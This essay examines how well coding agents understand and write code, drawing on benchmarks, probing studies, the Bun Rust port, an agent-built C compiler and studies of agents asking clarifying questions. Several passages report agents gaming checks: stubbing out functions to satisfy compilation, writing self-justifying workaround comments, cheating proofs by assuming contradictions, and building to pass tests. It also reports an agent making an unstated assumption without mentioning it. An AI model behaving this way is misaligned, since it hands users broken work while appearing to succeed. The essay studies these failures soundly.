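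Naur's view of documentation is a bigger problem for agents. He says new programmers have to acquire the theory by working with people who already have it, and that rebuilding it from the documents alone is "strictly impossible". When the team that has the theory breaks up, he calls the program dead, even if it still runs. An agent keeps nothing from one session to the next except what is in files, so on Naur's account, a program that only an agent has worked on is dead at the end of every session.

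*Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses this, arguing that because agents keep nothing in mind between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it. But an agent's need for a written theory doesn't show that writing can contain one. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that well-written prose can convey a program's theory very effectively. Group B is evidence against that, but not decisive, because its members may not have taken in everything they received, whereas an agent can reread the documentation in every session.

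### Predicting what a program will do

Execution is easier to test than theory. In *CRUXEval* (2024), a model reads a Python function and has to either predict the output for a given input or find an input that produces a given output. The 800 functions are 3 to 13 lines long. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a language model wrote them, and the benchmark's makers then removed any that needed complex arithmetic or many steps. Even so, the best open models of January 2024 predicted only 44 per cent of the outputs correctly.

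Models have improved a great deal since then. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, who are not the team that tested Codex, made the task harder. They used 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests, and didn't let the models run anything. One of the programs, shortened and with its variables renamed, looks like this:

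```python
zeros = ones = total = 0
for c in s:
    if c == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

For the input 00110, the total after each character is 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9, so the program prints 9. The long version of the question uses "01" repeated 501 times, for which the program prints 251,502. Two more questions about the long input ask for the values of the variables, one partway through the loop and the other just after it ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, excluding a few requests that got no response.

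| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

These questions make clear what the user wants, so *a* in the *a* × *h* model should be close to 1, and the wrong answers are mostly failures of skill. That supports the inability view for long runs. For short runs, it's hard to argue that a model that gets 93 per cent of answers right has no grasp of what code does. The second row also shows how much the same model depends on writing out its reasoning first, just as human programmers usually need pen and paper to trace a loop.

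A model can get the long run right without tracing every step. In the example, the first "01" adds 2 to the total, the second adds 4, the third adds 6, and so on, so the answer is 501 × 502. A model that notices this needs one multiplication instead of 1,002 steps, and a correct answer doesn't show which method it used. The questions about values inside the loop are harder to answer by a shortcut, though in this example a formula would work for them too.

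Why accuracy falls is less clear. A longer input changes which branches the program takes and how large the numbers get, and the questions about variables also require a structured answer. Chen, Bucur and colleagues checked whether errors increase with the total amount of data a model would have to track over the run. After adjusting for question type and model, they found no evidence of this in the Python programs. So having too much data to track may not be the only cause of the failures.

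The worst results came from a routine in NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. Across 30 inputs to this routine, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and no other setting produced a correct answer. One routine can't represent library code in general, but these results suggest that good performance on contest programs may not carry over to library code.

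### Same code, different meaning

A model can predict many of a program's outputs correctly without understanding what the program does in general. *EquiBench* (2025) tests reasoning about general behavior by having models judge whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they behave the same on every input. For example, one version of the club's function might keep the first member at each address, while another keeps the last. If Ada Moss is entered twice in identical rows, both versions return the same list, but if Ada and her husband are listed at the same address, the versions return different people. One input that produces different outputs proves that two programs are not equivalent, but matching outputs prove equivalence only if the tests cover every possible input. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Troshin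 and Chirkova that code models captured syntax well but little about equivalence. Those models are far older than today's agents.

Another test keeps the words of a program and changes what they mean. Python lets a programmer swap two built-in names:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

After a Python program swaps the functions `len` and `print`, `print("Ada")` returns 3, the length of the name, and `len("Ada")` displays the name on the screen. A person who reads the line that makes the swap can work this out, though it's easy to slip. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone et al., 2023) reported that language models did not recognise such swaps, and that larger models did worse.

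This failure doesn't show that the models of 2023 couldn't have worked out the swap if asked to trace the program line by line, though it looks like excellent evidence that they went by familiar names and ignored what the program did. The result resembles the Codex experiment with buggy examples. Hardly anybody swaps `len` and `print`, so a model that predicts the next piece of ordinary code will follow their usual meanings, and a better predictor will do so more consistently.

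*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that current agents can adapt to an unfamiliar language by metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce or transform other programs. An agent that writes a correct translator into a language still has to get that language's rules right, so success would count as a kind of understanding, even though the method could look like a way around it.

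*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model can answer the questions that normally show a person understands a concept without understanding it, so a single test would miss the failure. In programming, a model might correctly explain that an *idempotent* script has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, then write a supposedly idempotent script that charges the customer again on the second run. The paper describes this kind of failure as pervasive.

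On the inability view, the model had only memorised the definition of idempotence. Those who favour the wrong-target view can reply that it knew what idempotence was but didn't act on it. To test this, one could show the model several finished scripts and ask which are idempotent. If it sorts them correctly, it can apply the concept to code, and the fault lies in how it writes scripts. If it sorts them badly, it had probably only memorised the definition.

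### Looking inside the model

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacked some information or had it and didn't use it, so researchers also look at the model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a small separate program that predicts a fact from those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, a probe might double the first, subtract the second, and predict that the code works if the result is positive. It would then predict that the code works for the state (3, 1), which gives 5, and fails for (1, 4), which gives −2. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they already know the answer, then test the probe on new ones.

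In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small model to write programs that steer a robot called Karel around a grid with commands such as `move` and `turnRight`. Each of the 500,000 training examples showed five starting grids, the resulting grids, and a program that turns each starting grid into its result. The text never showed where the robot was between commands. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new tasks. Jin and Rinard used probes to try to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle while the model was writing. The simplest probe scored 63.2 per cent, and the most complex, a small neural network, scored 82.3 per cent.

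A probe like this can mislead. If the hidden state recorded only the starting grid and the commands so far, a capable probe could learn the rules of Karel and calculate the robot's position from that record. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing the meaning of the commands, so that `turnRight` moves the robot forward, for example, and `move` turns it left. They recalculated where the robot would have been and trained new probes to predict these positions from the original hidden states. If the states held only a record of commands, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones. They did worse, with the score for a probe of medium complexity falling from 79.1 to 66.7.

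So the model's states fitted the real meaning of the commands better than an invented one. But 66.7 is a high score for a meaning the model never encountered, which suggests that in both cases the probe computed part of the meaning itself instead of only reading it from the model's states.

The experiment also answers part of Bender and Koller's argument. Nobody had equipped this model to interpret examples of inputs and outputs, but it still learned something about execution from them by predicting text. The experiment doesn't refute their Java example, which excludes such inputs and outputs from the training data. The Karel programs had no variables or loops, so the experiment didn't test the problem Merrill and colleagues raise about names whose values change.

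Silva and colleagues recorded the hidden states of two open-weight models working as agents on real code, over 22,714 attempts at 1,231 tasks. They trained probes on these states to tell whether the current program would pass the benchmark's tests. Given one state from a working program and one from a failing program, the best probe ranked the working one higher about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probes could also predict, slightly better than chance, whether the program would work 25 steps later.

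That is consistent with an agent that knows whether its code works and plans ahead, but there are simpler explanations. Agents often run tests themselves, so the hidden state may simply record test output such as "3 failed". If the hidden state reflects how easy the task is, a probe could also use that to predict success 25 steps later, even if the agent had planned nothing. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the agent uses the information when it decides what to do.

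*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It describes probes that look for the final value of a variable in four code models. Most of them easily beat a random guess from the whole vocabulary, but they did only about as well as a guess among the values already visible in the prompt, which is right about 31 per cent of the time. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) adds that the rest of the model may not be able to read an answer from a hidden state even when an outside probe can.

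Finding out whether a model uses the information a probe can read requires an intervention. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes one in which researchers copy part of the hidden state for one program into the model while it judges another. If the model's verdict then changes from "incorrect" to "correct", that part of the state helped to determine it. The most useful version for the dispute over bad code would test an agent that is about to submit a broken program. If the agent's hidden state marked the program as broken, and changing that mark changed what the agent told the user, then it had the information and reported success anyway, which would be strong evidence for the view that agents aim at the wrong goal.

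### If the agent can simply run the code

A natural objection to most of these tests is that a coding agent doesn't need to predict what its program will do, because it can run the program and look, as human programmers do. Meta's experiments give this objection some support. Chen, Bucur and colleagues report that Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without records of Python programs running. The records raised its score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent. They didn't improve its score for repairing software on SWE-bench Verified, which after further training was 18.6 per cent without the records and 18.4 per cent with them. Both of those scores are low, so stronger models might benefit more.

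The reply works less well when the fault appears only on rare inputs. If a function fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the fault. Testing every input is usually impractical. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 500 years. The agent therefore has to read the code and work out which input might break it. In the tennis club example, the agent could run its function as often as it liked, but to find the fault it had to think of entering a couple.

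Running the code is also an unreliable check when several things happen at once. If two members vote online at the same moment, two processes may both read a count of 41 and both write 42, so one vote is lost. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a test run tries only one of them. The caching layer in Krystian Wojcicki's example had a fault of this kind that involved overlapping requests, so a test that sent one request at a time would always have passed. Special tools can force unusual orderings, but someone first has to suspect that the order matters.

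Finally, some code is too expensive or dangerous to try out, such as a script that emails every customer or a job that rewrites ten years of bank records. An agent can test it on a small copy, but a small copy can hide the problem. In the SQLite rewrite, the planner's fault would matter far more in a table of a million rows than it did in the table of 100. An agent with only the small table would have to predict from the code how the program would behave on the large one. Exact predictions get less reliable on long runs, as the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show, but here the agent only has to notice that the planner reads every row.

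## What agents achieve when the goal is precise

Some programming jobs come with a nearly complete statement of the goal and a way to check the result. For these jobs, *a* is close to 1 in the *a* × *h* model. The wrong-target view therefore predicts that agents will do very well, while the inability view predicts that they will keep failing.

### Programming contests

A programming contest problem states exactly what the program must read and print, and how much time and memory it may use. The judges run the program on hidden tests. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. The problems were new, so the system can't have memorised the answers.

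LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming contest problems sorted by difficulty. When Zheng and colleagues introduced it in June 2025, the models they tested solved none of the hard problems at the first attempt. That result is now out of date. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had an agent write programs for 50 of the hard problems, along with machine-checked proofs that their answers are right, and it succeeded on 14. This test was stricter than the contest because it required proofs, but laxer because the proofs didn't cover speed.

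The ICPC result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't program. But contest programs are short, and nobody has to maintain them afterwards.

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents rewrote it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been crashing Bun. The original had 535,496 lines, and the agents, running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, took 11 days.

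The old code served as the specification, since every Rust file had to behave like the Zig file it replaced. Bun's test suite covered much of that behavior. Its tests are in TypeScript, so they run unchanged on both the Zig and Rust versions, and on Linux they make about 1.4 million checks.

Sumner gave the agents a good deal of guidance. Before they wrote any code, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and he tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the change, had to find reasons it was wrong. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions and left the code to them.

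One of these corrections is good evidence for the wrong-target view. Sumner asked the agents to get every component to compile, and they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with stubs that do no real work. They also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within a few hours. The model hadn't changed, so it could write the real functions all along. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but it is the comparison that separates *a* from *h*.

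The port passed the whole test suite on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, but it still broke 19 things that he knows of, all since fixed. Most of these faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a call inside an `assert` runs in every build in Zig, whereas Rust's release builds leave out `debug_assert!` and anything inside it. One such call added a file to the list Bun uses to refresh a web page after an edit, so the refresh sometimes failed in release builds but worked in debug builds. Elsewhere, an agent set the size of a table to 64 instead of the 2,048 in the Zig code, and added a comment calling the number a placeholder until a later phase. Nobody came back to it, and large projects ran out of room for file names.

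The `debug_assert!` fault looks like a lapse of skill, because the target was clear and the reviewing agents did not catch it. The wrong table size looks more like unfinished work, because the agent had noted that the number was temporary.

Other copies of Claude and the tests did most of the checking, though Sumner also read a lot of the code side by side with the original. Less evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Prisma, which makes database tools, reported that the Rust version handled failures that had caused problems in the old one. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code has used the port since June.

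Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year. But the agents were translating Zig code that already defined which functions to write and how each one works, so the port is strong evidence that they can reproduce a design but only weak evidence that they could have created one. The same is true of Willison's (2026) smaller port of JustHTML, a library for reading web pages, which an agent translated from Python to JavaScript in four and a half hours.

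### A C compiler from scratch

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a job that left more of the design to the agents. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. The compiler had to be able to build Linux, and the agents had no internet access. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler builds a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor, and passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

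The specification consisted largely of tests and of other software. When the test suites ran out, the agents could compare their compiler with GCC, the established open-source one. They needed this for the kernel, because it is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' work. Carlini therefore wrote a program that works like this:

1. It compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
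2. If the kernel works, the fault isn't in the new compiler's share.
3. If the kernel breaks, the program hands some of that share back to GCC and tries again, which narrows down the files that cause the trouble.

Each agent could then work on a different bug.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' tests and environment, and didn't direct the agents while they worked. He says the check on their work has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise "Claude will solve the wrong problem". The compiler still fails on some projects, its assembler and linker (the parts that turn its output into a runnable file) are buggy, and the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off.

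Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read the published code and calls it a competent textbook implementation, the sort a strong undergraduate team might write early in a project (Lattner, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). But several design choices looked to him like attempts to pass tests rather than the more general solutions a human would have built. He doubts the compiler will do well on code beyond its test suite, and says its list of reported bugs appears to confirm this. His criticism supports the wrong-target view, because the agents built what Carlini could measure.

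Lattner also says Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, another well-known compiler project, from its training data into Rust. If he is right, the compiler is more like the Bun port than "from scratch" implies.

### Proving that code is correct

Even 1.4 million checks leave most inputs untried. *Formal verification* avoids this problem by proving that a program meets its specification on every input. In Dafny, a language made for this purpose, a method that returns the larger of two numbers takes three lines:

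```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b && (m == a || m == b)
{ if a > b { m := a; } else { m := b; } }
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, which requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. The proof checker considers each path through the program. On the first path, *a* is larger than *b* and the result is *a*. On the other path, *b* is at least as large as *a* and the result is *b*. The specification holds in both cases. For each path, the checker uses a logic solver to search for two integers that would send the program down that path and violate the specification. If the solver proves that no such pair exists for either path, the method is correct for every pair of integers.

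Loops are harder because the checker can't follow an unknown number of rounds. The programmer has to supply an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. Breen and colleagues give the example of a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Its invariant is that after *i* rounds, the sum is *i*(*i* + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when *i* and the sum are both 0. The next round adds *i* + 1, which makes the sum (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, so the invariant is still true. An agent has to find invariants as well as write the program.

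*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models usually had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 77 textbook algorithms, with equivalent specifications in all three languages. Verus is a checker for Rust programs, and Lean is a proof assistant that mathematicians also use. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

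| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, at least one model | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

Few goals are more precise than these, and many of the scores are low. But the algorithms in the last two rows are the same in every column, so the drop from Dafny to Lean mostly reflects how hard it is to write acceptable code and proofs in each language. Bursuc and colleagues found that models produce programs easily and struggle more with the proofs, so a model that can't prove its sorting routine correct may still have written a correct one.

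The scores also depend heavily on the model and its tools. The nine 2025 models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved, between them, only 8.1 per cent of 161 Lean tasks from the CLEVER benchmark. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the same benchmark to newer agents that could consult Lean as they worked. The best agent wrote and proved programs for 92.3 per cent of the tasks whose official specification was sound. The two percentages have different denominators, but that cannot account for such a large gap. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that a better verification method raised scores on another Lean benchmark from 15 to 55 per cent.

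### Useless programs with valid proofs

A proof guarantees only what the specification states. Suppose that a user wants the largest number in a list, but the specification merely requires a result that isn't negative:

```dafny
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= 0
{ m := 0; }
```

The checker accepts this, though the method returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. The example is adapted from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026). The tennis club could have the same problem. A function that returns an empty mailing list provably never repeats an address, but it also leaves every member without a ballot.

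Vempaty and colleagues reran an earlier method for generating verified code with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those had no `ensures` line, so their proofs covered matters such as whether the program finishes, but not whether its answer is right. The example in the model's instructions had no `ensures` line either, so the model wasn't cheating. In the researchers' own system, one agent writes the specification and another writes the program. Every finished program has a specification and a proof, but between 11 and 15 per cent still fail hidden tests.

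Breen and colleagues took 127 programs that their agent had proved correct for easy and medium contest problems, and ran them on the original contest tests. None gave a wrong answer, but only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, which the formal specifications generally didn't limit. Some of the slowness comes from translating Dafny into Python, but the agent still delivered what the checker could verify. The tests of the SQLite rewrite similarly compared answers but not speed.

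### How far to trust SWE-bench

The best-known scores for coding agents come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that human programmers had screened. The agent gets a problem report and the code as it was before the real fix. Hidden tests that failed before the real fix must then pass, and those that passed before must still pass. In November 2025, Willison listed scores of 76.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 77.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

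Some of the missing 22 to 24 per cent may come from faulty tests rather than agents' mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Suppose someone reports that the tennis club's mailing list drops one member of every couple. A flawed hidden test might call `clean_list(members, by="person")`, which uses an option that the real fix introduced but that isn't in the report. An agent that repaired the function without guessing the option's name would fail the test.

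The audit's 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems it examined, which were chosen because models found them hard. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of all 500 in the benchmark. If the tests for those 82 rejected every correct solution that didn't match the original, an agent that repaired everything properly would score only about 84 per cent. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. A score of 77 per cent can therefore understate an agent's skill on some problems and overstate it on others.

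SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, has similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. OpenAI has an interest in the result, because its own models are tested on these benchmarks. But academics found a higher error rate in the CLEVER benchmark. Sosso and colleagues identified arguable mistakes in 80 of its 161 official specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of them.

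Some of the code recorded as failing was correct, and other failures came from goals that were less precise than they looked. Both facts weaken the case that agents lack the skill to write correct code. Passing also proves less than it seems to, because maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass.

### The jump in November 2025

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the best of the scores Willison listed had risen by less than one point in two months. Yet many programmers say that agents became much more reliable around November. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, says they went from "often-work" to "mostly-work" that month, a more modest claim than the summary of his view in Lenny's Newsletter. He says he could then use them every day without spending most of his time on their mistakes. *November Inflection* (2026), on the software engineer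 Martin Fowler's website, also dates the change to November and names Claude Opus 4.5 as the main cause. It also names GPT-5.2, which didn't come out until December.

These are impressions, and the dates vary. Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, says that agents basically didn't work before December and have basically worked since. According to Fowler's site, the Christmas break gave busy people time to try the new models, so some of the apparent jump may reflect when they tried them. Enthusiasm may also have played a part. Willison had an agent write a JavaScript interpreter in Python that winter, and later called it buggy, slow and insecure.

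Carlini gave the compiler job to one Claude model after another, which comes closer to a measurement. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to write one that passed large test suites, but its compiler couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux. The goal was the same each time, so most of the improvement was probably in *h*, though Carlini may have improved the tests between attempts.

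Willison attributes the jump to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which OpenAI and Anthropic ran for most of 2025. If he is right, this would help explain why agents do so well on jobs like ports, where a test suite can check nearly everything, because the training gives them practice at that kind of work.

### What still fails

The best evidence for the view that agents lack the skill to write correct code comes from tasks where the goal is exact, the feedback is accurate and the agent has many attempts. On the contest problems that Breen and colleagues turned into formal specifications, GPT-5.5 solved 11.6 per cent in a single attempt. Their agent, which had up to 20 attempts and received the checker's messages after each, solved 56.4 per cent but still failed on most of the hard problems.

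Zhao and colleagues found that models do worst when correctness depends on an entire data structure. A red-black tree, for example, keeps data sorted and stays balanced by colouring each entry red or black so that every path from top to bottom passes the same number of black entries. Models can often prove that a rotation, which rearranges a few neighbouring entries, keeps the data in order. Proving that an insertion preserves the number of black entries on every path is much harder. Irwin makes a similar complaint about mental models, as does Heikkilä about production software.

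Even so, some of the failures in Zhao and colleagues' tests came from pursuing the wrong goal. Dafny accepted Gemini-3 Flash's work on 55.8 per cent of the tasks, but the score fell to 40.3 per cent after a second model removed solutions that cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A program can cheat by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. On the other 44 per cent of tasks, the model couldn't satisfy Dafny in 15 rounds of repair, even with cheating. A wrong goal doesn't explain those failures well. Gemini-3 Flash isn't the strongest model, though, and it may have lacked skill at proofs more than skill at programming.

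In Carlini's compiler project, agents missed a precise goal that didn't involve proofs. Many PC processors start in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The agents' compiler can produce correct 16-bit code, but the result is over 60 kilobytes. The goal is a single number that anyone can check against the size of a file. Carlini tried hard to get the agents past this and other limits but didn't fully succeed, and their compiler calls GCC for this step. He also found that new features and fixes frequently broke working code, even though he had added stricter tests to prevent this. A better statement of the goal would hardly have helped with the file size, but a better model might, since Opus 4.6 had already built the Linux kernel, which Opus 4.5 couldn't do.

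## What happens when the request leaves things out

The size limit for the 16-bit code was a single number, but most people who ask for software can't state what they want so exactly. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that the hardest single part of building software is "deciding precisely what to build". He separated the essential difficulty of software, working out what the program should do in every situation, from the accidental difficulty of writing those decisions down in a programming language.

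Coding agents mostly remove what Brooks called accidental difficulty, which comes from putting a design into code rather than from working out what the software should do. If writing the code takes half of the effort on a project, an agent that does it instantly only doubles the speed. Brooks pointed out that a tenfold gain would require accidental difficulty to account for more than nine tenths of the work.

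He also thought clients can't supply the rest in advance, because they usually don't know which questions they have to answer and can't specify a modern program completely until they have tried some versions of it. So even a careful request to an agent is incomplete. The tennis club's secretary may not think about couples until she sees a list with one partner from each couple missing.

### Ten open choices

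The secretary's request leaves more than the couples open. The agent has to decide whether "4 Mill Lane" and "4 Mill Ln" are the same address, what to do with members who have no address, whose name goes first on a shared envelope, and whether to overwrite the old list. Suppose there are ten such choices, and the agent guesses each one as she would with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten match is

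0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An agent that is right nine times out of ten on each choice therefore delivers exactly what she wanted in about one job out of three. If it asks her about five of the choices, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The calculation assumes that the guesses are independent and that every choice matters, but users don't care about many of the choices. Still, real requests leave out several details that matter. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) covers 163 real software issues and reports an average of 4.53 points per issue that the programmer needs but the issue doesn't spell out.

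Agents also guess some unstated requirements much better than others. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini prompts that stated only some of the requirements. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. For requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, that share was 22.9 per cent. The club's rule about couples is one of these, because it matters only when two members share an address. One wrong guess is enough to spoil the job, and an agent that guesses nine choices correctly with probability 0.99 each and a tenth with probability 0.2 gets all ten right only about 18 per cent of the time.

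These models are old by now, and most of the tasks were not programming. But Yang and colleagues found another problem that probably hasn't gone away. A model may meet a requirement that the prompt leaves out, then stop meeting it after an update. When the prompt didn't ask for text that is easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to write it than the May version.

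### Four ways to deal with a gap

When an agent reaches an open choice, it can do one of four things:

1. It can look for the answer in the existing files. Last year's address labels might say "Mr and Mrs Moss", which would suggest that couples share an envelope.
2. It can ask whether two members at one address should each get a ballot. This costs the secretary a few seconds, though fifty such questions would take her longer than doing the job herself.
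3. It can choose, and state the assumption in its report: "I kept one member per address." If she reads the report, she can catch the mistake before she posts anything.
4. It can choose and not mention it, as the agent did.

When a request leaves out details, a competent developer looks for them in the files, and asks if they aren't there and a wrong choice would cause serious problems. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do the same. They had GPT-4o shorten each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to a vague summary. Six models then worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary plus a conversation with a second language model, which played the person who had reported the issue and knew the details.

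After a conversation with the user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80 per cent, Deepseek-v2 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 per cent. But in this part of the experiment, the agents were told that the user had hidden details and that they had to ask for them.

In another part, the agents got either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. When merely invited to ask about anything unclear, Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44 per cent of the summaries. When told emphatically that success depended on asking, it missed only 18 per cent of the summaries and asked about just 3 per cent of the full issues. So Sonnet 4 could tell complete issues from incomplete ones much better than its normal behaviour suggested. By the definition Chen and colleagues used for Codex, that counts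 as a skill the model had but didn't use. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, however strongly the instructions encouraged questions.

An agent that asks questions also has to be able to use the answers. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 got nearly the same amount of information from the simulated user, but Sonnet fixed 39.6 per cent of the issues and Haiku 26.8 per cent. Most of that difference probably comes from programming skill.

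### How much questions recover

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models and larger jobs. They based 100 tasks on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements, and then builds the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test. Of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks (67 per cent) and GLM-5.3 Flash the fewest (39 per cent).

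For two of the models, the researchers also ran the tasks without any questions and with the complete requirements supplied at the start. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

With questions, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered 62 per cent of what it had lost, and GLM-5.3 Flash recovered 52 per cent. In the *a* × *h* model, Luna's *h* is 0.75, and its *a* rises from 0.06 / 0.75 = 0.08 without questions to 0.49 / 0.75 = 0.65 with them.

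The very low *a* of 0.08 is weak evidence about the model, because some of the missing details, such as the exact way to start the program, would be nearly impossible for anyone to guess. The 26-point gap between 49 and 75 per cent is stronger evidence, because the client had all the answers and Luna either didn't ask for them or didn't make good use of them. The 25 per cent of tasks that Luna failed even with complete requirements support the inability view, since missing information can't explain those failures.

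Li and colleagues also checked what the agents had understood by having a separate copy of each agent answer questions about 512 requirements after the interview. The code met 86 to 91 per cent of the requirements that the copy answered correctly, depending on the model, but only 34 to 68 per cent of those it got wrong. For 6 to 8 per cent of all requirements, the model could explain what the client wanted but the code didn't deliver it, so the fault lay in *k* or *h*, not in *r*.

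### Gaps that appear during the work

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) got much worse results. They built 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries. In each, they hid, made vague or contradicted three to five facts the agent needed. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions at any time. The table shows results for the software tasks, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

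| Model | Solved with everything stated (%) | Solved with gaps and a colleague to ask (%) | Gaps cleared up by asking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |

On the database queries, the best model was Opus 4.6, which fell from 90.7 to 39.3 per cent.

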